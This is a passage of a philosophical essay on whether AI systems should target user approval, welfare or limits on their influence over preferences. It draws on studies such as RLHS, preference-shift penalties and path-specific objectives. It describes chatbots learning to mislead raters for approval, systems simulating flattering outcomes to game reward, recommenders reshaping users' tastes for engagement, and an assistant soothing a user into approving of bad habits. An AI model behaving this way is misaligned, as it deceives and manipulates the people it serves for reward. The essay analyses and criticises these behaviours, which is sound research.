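| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

If a platform made its videos harder to resist, its users would watch more but fare worse. If it instead doubled the number of worthwhile videos, with p at zero, users would watch 10 and gain 20, so longer viewing can leave users either better or worse off.

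In the model, System 2 also decides whether to use the platform at all. At p = 0.95 it would choose not to, so when someone deletes an app they use for hours a day, that decision provides evidence their total viewing time can't. But someone who keeps the app may not be benefiting from it, as the students who feared missing out on TikTok showed.

Kleinberg and colleagues identify welfare with System 2, which assumes an answer to the question Bernheim and Rangel leave open. This seems right for a man who regrets every late night, but less obviously right for someone whose deliberate side has absorbed the idea that all leisure is a waste of time and who is happiest acting on impulse. The model also takes System 2's values as given, so it offers no protection against an AI system that changes them. Mira, who gave up her quartet for short videos, now prefers the videos even on reflection, so the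 model counts them as better for her.

### Judging with hindsight

Asking people later can also improve the evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings encourages chatbots to mislead, because people rate advice by how they expect it to turn out and the chatbot can influence what they expect. In one of their settings, a chatbot advises shoppers. A customer who wants a television with a certain feature may give the chatbot a high rating for saying that a cheap model has it, before discovering that it doesn't.

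Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a plausible simulated outcome before they rate the advice. The evaluator learns that the television lacks the feature and then judges the advice. Liang and colleagues tested this in shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Chatbots trained this way served users' goals better than those trained on immediate ratings, in both simulations and human evaluations.

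They also show in theory that the method can reduce the incentive to mislead even if the chatbot's own model of the world generates the simulated outcomes. A false claim about the television earns no better rating if the evaluator sees the television before rating the claim. This partly answers the worry about a system that both simulates the better conditions and is trained to satisfy the preferences formed under them. But the answer depends on keeping the simulation separate from the reward. If training also rewarded the model for outcomes that evaluators liked, it could learn to simulate flattering ones.

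Hindsight supplies some of the information Brandt and Railton wanted, without requiring anyone to live every life. It works best where people know what they want and are mistaken only about whether they will get it. The shopper wanted the feature before she bought the television and still wants it afterwards, so the method assumes little more than that she knows better once she has seen the television.

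When advice changes what people want, someone must also decide whose hindsight counts and how long to wait for it. Liang and colleagues' experiments don't address this, because buying a television or choosing a restaurant rarely changes what a person cares about. In Bob's case, approval would come after a month of conspiracy theories, so their method is close to final reward and has the same weakness.

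## Does making welfare the target avoid the problem?

If Bob's approval comes only after a month of conspiracy theories, a designer might tell the system to make his life go better rather than seek his approval. The system's behaviour then depends on what the designer thinks a good life consists of. Under a preference-satisfaction theory, the target is Bob's preferences again, but under hedonism or an objective-list theory it is not.

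### Happier, or easier to please?

A hedonist would have the system raise pleasure. Others would have it raise life satisfaction, which is how well people judge their lives to be going overall. The system can observe neither directly, so it would work from what people report, often on a scale from 0 to 10.

Suppose Nora, a nurse, rates her life 6 in January and 8 in December, although her circumstances are the same. She may have adapted, so that the night shifts that used to make her miserable no longer bother her. She may have recalibrated the scale, so that after a year of caring for dying patients she reserves the low numbers for much harder lives and gives an 8 to a life she feels and thinks about exactly as before. Or she may have changed her standards and no longer think that a good life requires a house and children.

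| What changed | If welfare is pleasure | If welfare is life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation: the night shifts hurt less | Her life got better | It got better only if she also judges it better |
| Recalibration: the same life gets a higher number | Measurement error | Measurement error |
| Altered standards: she asks less of a good life | It got better only if she also feels better | Her life got better |

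A careful questionnaire could correct for recalibration, for example by having Nora rate descriptions of other people's lives on the same scale. But it should not correct for adaptation if welfare is pleasure, or for altered standards if welfare is life satisfaction, because in those cases the change really does improve her welfare.

This gives a system an easy way to score well. Suppose Nora's satisfaction is ten times the share of her hopes she has realised. She has realised six of her ten hopes, so she scores 6. Helping her realise one more would raise the score to 7 and might take years. Talking her out of the other four would raise it to 10. Breakey would point out that people often benefit from giving up hopeless desires, but the system gains just as much by talking her out of a hope she could have realised.

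Hedonism avoids one earlier failure, because Parfit's addictive drug brings no pleasure. But a system that maximised pleasure would have a reason to look for a pleasant drug, or to make people enjoy whatever is easiest to supply.

### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines being married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would erase these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If he takes it, his desires will be better satisfied over his lifetime. In a variation, the pill would make him want only to learn about the world. He would leave Sam and his career, live modestly and read about science all day, and he would score higher on every general measure of subjective well-being, including pleasure and life satisfaction.

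Arneson would have had a happy and fulfilling life without the pill, and afterwards he has no false beliefs, so neither misery nor ignorance explains what is wrong with taking it. If he refuses, a system that maximises his subjective well-being will still have a reason to give it to him. John Rawls objected that theories of this kind treat people as "bare persons", who would give up any attachment for greater well-being.

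One defence of making welfare the target is that Arneson is wrong to refuse the pill. People do misjudge their own good, often by neglecting how they will feel later, as a smoker does when he ignores the illness he will have at sixty. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the passion for science articles, so he is not neglecting any attitude he has or will have. A hedonist can answer that Arneson still misses out on pleasure, just as a child who never hears music misses something without knowing it. This seems right about the child, who has nothing to give up, but Arneson would have to give up nearly everything he cares about.

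One could also accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but forbid anyone to force it on him. This rule makes sense in practice because forced changes destroy trust and whoever makes them may be wrong about the benefits. But the risk of being wrong shrinks as a system gets better at predicting how people will feel, and if the pill is better for Arneson, a designer who adds the rule is denying him a benefit. Another reply is that his two sets of attitudes are too different to compare. That would imply that his friends should be neither glad nor sad if he swallowed the pill by accident, and would have no reason to take it out of his hand.

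Some philosophers reject the pill by counting only the satisfaction of preferences people already have or would have anyway. On this view, Arneson's happy reading can't make up for the loss of Sam. The drawback is that helping a child come to love music doesn't count either, except where it serves something the child already wants. A compromise would give new preferences some weight, so that the pill is better for Arneson only if the gain is large enough, but a powerful system would then look for a stronger pill. Both approaches are repairs to preference-satisfaction theory, so they don't help a designer who wants a target that does not depend on preferences.

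### Lists and capabilities

On an objective list, Arneson's score depends on what he has, not on how he feels about it, so the pill can't raise it just by changing his feelings. If friendship, love and knowledge are on the list, the television version of the pill makes his life worse, however delighted he is. For the same reason, talking Nora out of her hopes doesn't by itself raise her score.

The science version is harder, because it gives him more knowledge. Suppose it lowers his score for relationships from 8 to 0 and raises his score for knowledge from 6 to 10. If the two count equally, his total falls from 14 to 10. If knowledge counts three times as much, his total rises from 26 to 30, and the system should give him the pill. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would limit such trades with critical thresholds, below which a gain in one good cannot make up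 for a loss in another. With a threshold of 3 for relationships, the system should not give him the pill, whatever the weights. But the designer then has to choose the threshold as well as the weights.

Capabilities, or real opportunities, are also hard to inflate by changing someone's mood. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites London and Heidari's formal account of AI assistance, which defines well-being by capabilities and by what people actually do and are. Their account distinguishes help that advances a person's life plan from help with trivial benefits.

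A target made only of opportunities would still miss much of what happened to Mira, who left her quartet for short videos but could still go back to it. A system that maximised opportunities would keep the quartet going, but its score would not fall if Mira never wanted to play again. The target could also include the capability to form and revise one's own aims, which Nussbaum includes in her list as practical reason. Someone would then have to decide whether a year of carefully adjusted videos had damaged that capability, and Mira says it has not.

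Defining welfare by a list of goods doesn't remove the incentive to change what people want. If Arneson preferred television to his friends, a system that counted friendship as welfare could score higher by changing his mind. It would probably also wean Bob off conspiracy theories and nudge Diana to exercise, which many people would welcome. But if the list included artistic achievement and left out enjoyment, the system would keep Derek writing poems even though he hated it. The direction in which the system pushes people therefore depends on the list. It may also push harder than a system that serves their present wishes, because their resistance is now an obstacle.

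The system also needs a measure of each good. If it counts messages between friends, Goodhart's law applies to that count as it does to clicks. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for a recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. The system could instead ask Nora how close she feels to her friends, but she could recalibrate that scale too, or come to expect less of a friend.

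### Who writes the list?

The usual objection to objective lists is paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. The list may be wrong about a particular person. It might include company, for example, when she thrives alone. Better evidence about people could correct that mistake, but even if the list is right, she may be entitled to live as she chooses. Adding autonomy to the list only partly answers this second objection, because a system that adds up scores will override her choices whenever the other gains are large enough.

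The scale of AI makes the objection more serious. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so one company's idea of a good life could reach all of them. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, nevertheless argues that developers should aim at human flourishing as well as at preventing harm. It compares an AI system to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want expert judgement rather than mere obedience but keep the final decision. It also argues that a developer who only forbids harm has already made value judgements without admitting it. For example, a model might refuse to help build a bomb but agree to help run a factory farm more efficiently.

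Laukkonen and colleagues respond to the worry about paternalism by letting people choose what the system should aim at. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to bring her actions into line with her own higher goals, from the pursuit of goals that someone else defines or enforces for her. A user could choose plain obedience or a system that supports her long-term development. They decline to pick one theory of welfare, and treat pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtues as interacting parts of a good life.

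This makes the proposal much less paternalistic, but it also makes a preference the final authority, because a person's choice of guide is itself an expressed preference. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves reject purely preference-based alignment, partly because preferences are unstable. Moving the choice up a level has some advantage, since a decision that someone makes once, in a calm hour, is harder to manipulate than hundreds of clicks. But Mira had also consented to her service, and a system that talks to someone every day can influence whether they renew the arrangement.

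Edelman and colleagues try to constrain what counts as a value without saying which values people should have. They propose "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things that matter. In one of these models, a value is something a person attends to when making a choice, and not merely as a means to something else. The wish for wealth would usually not qualify. An assistant using such a model might ask a user who wants to be healthy whether she cares about vitality and joy or about living as long as possible.

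They also suggest distinguishing growth from drift by asking whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. This test is stricter than asking whether Mira endorses her new value. She would have to say what she had overlooked when she loved the cello, and "I enjoy the videos now" would not be an answer. The test's weakness is that a persuasive system could supply her with a better answer.

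### What researchers have tested

*Full-Stack Alignment* describes the thick-model approach as still mostly theoretical, but researchers have tried one method it builds on, Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People often begin with a slogan or a verdict, and the model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Someone who began with "Don't do it" and an appeal to the Bible might end up attending to whether the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience.

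Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These comparisons form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, and it bears on who should write the list. But it only shows whether people accept the procedure, not whether the girl would fare better after the conversation.

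Ruan offers a theory of economic value without an experiment. It defines the value of a system or policy as the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, accounting for the distribution of benefits and for social and planetary limits. Ruan proposes this definition partly because AI can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Ruan leaves the equations and calibration for later, arguing that several value judgements must come first, including who counts, which dimensions matter, what to compare the outcome with, how far ahead to look and who may legitimately decide. A system cannot maximise value in this sense until somebody has settled these questions.

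Most existing benchmarks of flourishing test what a model writes, not how its users fare. Laukkonen and colleagues say that current evaluations, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, largely consist of single questions and answers. MoReBench uses experts' criteria to grade how transparently and consistently a model reasons through moral problems under five ethical frameworks. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still leave its users lonelier.

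Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want studies that follow people over time, as the month-long trial of friendly chatbots did. Such studies are slow, so the researchers also suggest looking for early signs of flourishing, such as changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Users report these changes themselves, so a flattering chatbot might raise their scores. A more robust measure they discuss is whether a system helps someone finish a task while building their skill to do it alone. A tutor could check this by taking the AI away and setting another problem, which flattery would not help the pupil solve.

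Even this measure needs a judgement about what is good for the person. A pupil who came to learn algebra has gained something if she can now do it alone, but a shopkeeper who wanted a working spreadsheet may not need to learn how to build one.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, makes the same distinction. It treats relying on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code without wanting to learn to write it. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

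Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards, as well as their autonomy and well-being, which includes long-term flourishing. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. But Claude should also avoid being paternalistic, and Anthropic admits that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users.

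Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of the good by drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. The constitution says that people see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. Amanda Askell, its main author, also appealed to shared ethics in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), saying that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

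Anthropic thus combines two approaches. Endorsement on reflection is an idealised preference, and it raises all the questions about what the reflection involves. The accumulated wisdom is a short, uncontroversial objective list, much like the platitudes that Hausman relies on. Such a list can rule out flattering a lonely user, but it is less useful for deciding how to treat a user who has friends, sleeps well and would rather talk to Claude.

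OpenAI puts more weight on the user's own choices. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the corresponding document for its models, aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It gives as many instructions as possible the lowest level of authority, so that context alone can override them, and one stated reason is to avoid paternalism. In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants the models to follow a chain of command because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

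The difference is one of emphasis. OpenAI's document also rules out using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy, and users can't override its most basic rules. In an earlier account of the document, OpenAI wanted models to give critical feedback and avoid steering users with an agenda. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, which is a judgement about what is good for them, whatever they ask for.

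Edelman and colleagues criticise both kinds of document for stating values as plain text, with too little structure to show how they fit together. A model told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that strict rules fail in unforeseen situations and that judgement works better there. It accepts that relying on judgement makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a serious drawback here, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model weighed a user's welfare well or merely wrote as if it had. Anthropic publishes evaluations of how Claude protects users' well-being, but they concentrate on conversations about suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy, where people widely agree about what a bad answer looks like.

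### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model behind the flattery episode that April, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some said they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored the model to paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. Companies have ordinary reasons to retire old products, so the withdrawal was not necessarily a judgment about users' welfare alone. But OpenAI still had to choose between what some users plainly wanted and what it thought best to offer.

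The users had a good case. Most were adults who had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with its replacement, which OpenAI could not do for them. Even if it had been a mistake to make them attached to the model, taking it away caused real distress.

However, a strong protest is poor evidence that a model benefited its users. Someone the model had helped through a divorce would object to losing it, and so would someone who had stopped seeing friends because of it. Keeping every model that people had grown attached to would also favour those that created the most attachment. But these are better reasons for caution about building such models than for withdrawing them abruptly, since giving users time to adjust would have spared some of the distress without encouraging new attachments.

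How those users fared afterwards would be better evidence than how strongly they complained. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to lose a model immediately or some months later, and compare the two groups' moods, friendships and sleep while only the first group has lost it. Restoring GPT-4o to those who paid for it could not provide this comparison, because the people who most wanted it back were the most likely to pay.

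## Can the system's influence be limited instead?

A designer who cannot tell whether Mira is better off with her short videos could still limit how far the service may change what she wants. The limit would apply whether the change was good or bad for her, so it seems to require no theory of welfare.

### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested such a limit on simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the user values an item more the better it matches that direction. At each step, the recommender offers a selection and the user picks from it. The user's taste then shifts towards one that future selections seem likely to satisfy, following an economic model in which people partly choose convenient preferences. All users start with tastes near 130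 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly than those with nearby tastes, so a recommender can serve them more reliably and gains by moving users to those regions.

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole run drove users' tastes into a single region. One that optimised only one step ahead had the same effect, but it was much weaker.

A real platform cannot observe tastes directly, so the researchers also tried to infer them from 7,500 recorded runs of recommender selections and user choices. They trained a neural network to estimate a user's current taste from past choices. They then predicted the user's next choice from that estimate, using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices, and adjusted the network when the prediction was wrong. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had it make a selection, used the network to simulate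 the user's choice, added that choice to the history and repeated the process. The estimates were about as good as those of a method given exact information about how the users' preferences change.

Carroll and colleagues did not try to define a bad change. They chose two reference tastes that they were willing to trust: the user's initial taste, and the taste the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. They then trained a system to maximise the sum of three scores, which value the chosen items by the user's taste at the time and by each of the two references. Items that please only the changed user therefore earn less. The totals below are averages over 1,000 runs, with both training and scoring based on full knowledge of how the simulated users change:

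| Tastes that score the chosen items | Plans ahead, no penalty | Looks one step ahead, no penalty | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random recommender | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead pleased its users with items that had no value by their original tastes. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the researchers had trained the penalised system to maximise that sum, so the rise does not show that users fared better.

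The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the system only on the network's simulated users. The penalised system scored 5.48 by users' tastes at the time and 5.61 by their initial tastes. But the network overestimated the unpenalised system's score by initial tastes, putting it at 1.28 instead of −0.08. It ranked the two systems correctly but understated how far the unpenalised one had led people from what they first wanted.

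It is less clear what the penalty measures. Carroll and colleagues define the distance between a user's tastes and a reference as the chosen items' score under the user's tastes at the time minus their score under the reference. With the user's initial tastes as the reference, this is 7.57 without the penalty and −0.93 with it, but a true distance cannot be negative. The quantity measures how much better the chosen items suit the new tastes than the old ones, not how much the tastes have changed. If a reader who loves history and poetry lost all interest in poetry, the measure would stay at zero as long as the system recommended only history.

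Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a system planning ahead would gain from changing people, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. They also call the method conservative because it penalises good changes along with bad ones. Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024, with the cases of Bob's lock-in and Derek the poet, that neither reference is safe by itself.

### Removing the reason to influence

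Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's incentive to change people. They call a part of the world delicate if a system should not use it as a means to an end, and a reader's preferences could be one such part. An action can affect the reward along several causal paths, and a path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

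A news site, for example, might choose between a calm story and an angry one today, with the same front page tomorrow either way. The calm story gets 5 clicks today, and the reader clicks 5 times tomorrow. The angry story gets 4 clicks today, but it gives the reader a taste for outrage that leads to 10 clicks tomorrow. A system that maximises total clicks runs the angry story, because it brings 14 clicks and the calm story brings 10. A path-specific objective counts tomorrow's clicks as if today's story had not affected the reader's tastes, so tomorrow counts for 5 clicks whichever story runs. The totals are then 10 for the calm story and 9 for the angry one, and the system runs the calm story.

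But if the angry story gets 6 clicks today, its path-specific total is 11, so the system will run it and the reader will acquire a taste for outrage. Under this objective, the system gains nothing from that change but has no reason to avoid it. Every best policy still changes the reader, so an influence incentive remains in the broad sense that includes side effects. For the same reason, the objective would not stop misleading headlines that win clicks immediately.

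*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* distinguishes avoiding the use of something as a means from avoiding changes to it. The first can be the better aim. If a maths tutor's designers treat a pupil's self-confidence as delicate, the tutor cannot score higher by flattering her into doing more exercises, but it can still make her more confident by teaching her well. A penalty on changes in her confidence would discourage both the flattery and the good teaching.

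Designers still have to decide which parts of a person are delicate. If they protect Bob's preferences but not his beliefs, a system can get more clicks by convincing him of conspiracy theories. If they protect his beliefs too, a news site no longer gains anything by leaving him better informed, because the later clicks that result do not count.

### Influence compared with what?

The penalty and the path-specific objective both rely on a comparison with a person the system has not influenced. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described the ideal comparison as a user who could see all the available content and process it without depending on a small, biased selection. No such user exists, so they used a random recommender as an approximation. But a random recommender also influences people. In the simulation, its users drifted towards the region opposite the one the engagement-maximising system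 favoured. On a real platform, a random selection would reflect whatever people upload, so if most uploads were celebrity gossip, the supposedly uninfluenced user would be someone who had mostly been shown gossip.

A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a random recommender. Inaction by an AI companion would mean that it stopped replying, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest that this can be a severe intervention for someone who has confided in it for a year. Carroll and colleagues advised designers in 2024 to be especially wary of influence where inaction is hardest to define. That advice is reasonable, but a designer can't use it to decide whether the companion should answer the next message.

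*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, lets the baseline for judging a system's influence vary with the setting. In some settings, designers would compare the system with minimal intervention, but they might compare an educational system with a human tutor. The choice of baseline can determine whether the influence is allowed. Suppose Diana's liking for exercise would be 20 out of 100 without a trainer, 60 with a good human trainer and 65 with the AI trainer. The AI has moved her by 45 points compared with no trainer but by only 5 compared with the human trainer, so a limit of 10 points would forbid the nudging on the first baseline and permit it on the second. Anyone who prefers the human trainer as the baseline already treats a trainer's usual influence as acceptable.

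Kanwal and Tran also concede that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. A limit based on that comparison would prevent a system from helping an addict want the drug less. In such cases, they think a system may have to intervene to preserve someone's agency.

If a service may move Mira by 5 points a year from wherever she stands each January, it can move her by 50 points in a decade without breaking the rule. Measuring from a single starting date avoids this, but then someone has to estimate what she would have liked ten years later without the service. Comparing her with other people won't help if they have all been using the service too.

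### Letting people decide which influence they accept

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper opens with a woman called Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Afterwards, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first request was partly about which of her future wishes the assistant should obey.

Preferences of this kind are meta-preferences, which concern one's other preferences and how they change. The economist David George wrote in 2001 about markets that create desires people would rather not have, and Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and colleagues later applied the idea to AI. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their own model so that a person's evaluations can score the move from one evaluative state to another. This would let the model distinguish persuading Bob from wearing him down. Natural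 Bob could, for example, give −1,000 to becoming a conspiracy theorist through repeated exposure and 0 to becoming one after examining the evidence.

A limit on the system's influence would still have to specify whose meta-preferences count. If Alice's original instruction always binds the assistant, she can never change her mind about food, even for good reasons. If her latest instruction replaces the original, the assistant can influence what she asks for. In a second version of the story, Alice's assistant learns during training that she will be more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health than if it keeps encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up content to eat badly and approves of its help. A delay would offer some protection. For example, if Alice could cancel her instruction only after repeating the request for a month, she could not cancel it because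 of a sudden craving, but the assistant could still lead her to cancel it by soothing her worries throughout the month.

One could instead judge the process of change, whatever the person thinks of the result. The researcher Nora Ammann describes this task as distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. Drawing on her work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets a person's values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. For instance, someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better is changing her own values voluntarily.

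This kind of test is harder to cheat than a test of approval. If a service lied to Mira in March, her being pleased in December doesn't change that. But a system can also influence how someone explores and chooses. It might introduce her to ten hobbies, present nine of them badly, and let her freely take up the tenth. We can call this manipulation only if we have a standard for presenting hobbies fairly.

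### Five constraints at once

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, while treating five meta-preferences as constraints. They do not claim that these five are the only correct ones. Using several constraints should make cheating harder, since a policy has to satisfy them all, but a system could satisfy most of them by changing the person.

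Inner coherence limits the conflict between someone's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a person who works more to support a family until the work undermines that commitment, and they would restore coherence by revising the goal of earning more. A system could also restore it by making the person care less about the family. Their suggested measures of disagreement are symmetric, so they show the same improvement whether the goal or the commitment changes.

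Reflective endorsement requires that the person not look back with too much regret at the end of the period. The system has already changed the person who makes this judgement, so the requirement has the same weakness as final reward, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would meet it.

Epistemic integrity requires that a system not increase the expected factual error in any belief that shapes what someone wants. This would stop Bob's conversion if the theories are false. A system cannot satisfy this constraint as easily by influencing the person, because beliefs are checked against the evidence. But the constraint would not rule out the influence on Mira, who has no false beliefs about her videos, or on Ana, if the system had told her only true things in a convenient order.

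Under the constraint on empowerment, the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping that person's options open. A system could avoid this constraint by making people easier to predict. The simulated recommender of 2022 had an incentive to do this, because its reward was higher when users chose less randomly.

Bounded influence caps how far a person's preferences may differ from what they would have been under the baseline policy. It is the most robust of the five because winning the person's approval does not help a system meet the cap. However, its formula needs repair because it compares only the average preferences under a policy with the average under the baseline. Suppose someone's political views start at 0 on a scale from −10 to 10 and would stay there without the system. A policy that is equally likely to move her to either end of the scale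 leaves the average at 0, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole distribution of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do when they define influence, would fix this.

A second formula is supposed to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it caps their distance from the baseline at each step. With a cap of 5, it allows a sudden jump of 4 but not a gradual drift to 6. Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch, and neither mistake counts against the idea.

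Mira's case is harder to repair. She is at ease with her preference, endorses it, believes nothing false about it and could rejoin the quartet tomorrow, so only the cap on influence restrains the service. If designers measure both systems' influence against no intervention, a cap low enough to protect Mira's cello playing will also stop Diana's trainer from getting Diana to exercise. They could give the trainer a more generous baseline or a larger allowance, but they would need a reason to treat the two systems differently, and the obvious reason is that exercise is good for Diana.

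### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the assumption that aligning a system with someone means satisfying that person's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, so preferences are useful information about what people care about but should not be the target. Hausman similarly treats preferences as evidence of welfare, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not make welfare the target either. They propose that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good tutor or assistant.

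In their view, developers already do this without saying so. Raters who judge whether a chatbot's reply follows instructions or avoids harm are assessing its quality as a reply, not reporting what they would want for themselves. Such judgements can guide a system within a narrow task. When buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, so a single score may be adequate. A single score will not be enough to guide how an assistant deals with someone over ten years.

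Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal assistant that doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that she wants the same things at work and at home. When she faces a hard choice, such as between the fiddle and philosophy, it helps her understand the options and does not pretend to know which is better. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and it refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

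Role norms can distinguish Bob from Diana, which no rule based only on their scores and transitions could do. People hire a personal trainer to push them when they are tired, within limits, but nobody thinks a news service's job includes turning readers into conspiracy theorists. These norms draw on what people know about trainers and newspapers. They are less decisive about Mira, because radio stations and concert halls have always tried to shape their audiences' tastes, and there is no settled norm about how far an entertainment service may go.

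Where norms are unsettled, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. The parties could agree on a limited set of requirements without ranking every outcome on a common scale, just as road users accept traffic rules while heading for different places. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this to be much easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences. They would also require the terms to be fair, since the strongest party could otherwise dictate them.

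The parties may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. They add that if a system has little effect on outsiders, it is no great loss for each party to run one that serves its own goals. But this second answer removes the proposal's benefit for AI companions. A companion mainly affects its user, so without agreement each user would have a companion that serves the user's own goals, which the companion may have changed.

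The negotiators are open to influence too. If millions of people have grown attached to AI companions before anyone negotiates norms for these systems, many will argue for norms that protect the attachment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that oppressive social norms can shape preferences against a person's own interests, and the same can happen to preferences about norms. Hypothetical agreement does not avoid the problem, because someone must decide whether the imagined parties are people as they are now or people who never had a companion.

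Negotiation has some protection that a private conversation lacks. It takes place in public and can include parents, therapists and people who have never used a companion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour agreements that the parties can justify to one another, so a user would have to give a reason for a norm, not just show how strongly she wants it. To change the outcome, a system would have to influence many people with opposing interests. This makes capture less likely, but still possible for a company whose products most of those people use every day.

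### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

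The law thus combines a baseline, what people would otherwise have decided, with a test of harm. This makes it much narrower than a cap on influence and leaves tutors and trainers free to change people for the better. A court can apply it without a complete theory of welfare when the harm is obvious, as when a chatbot tricks someone out of their savings. Mira's service would probably escape the ban, because it told her what it was going to do and a regulator would have to show that giving up the cello for videos she enjoys is a significant harm.
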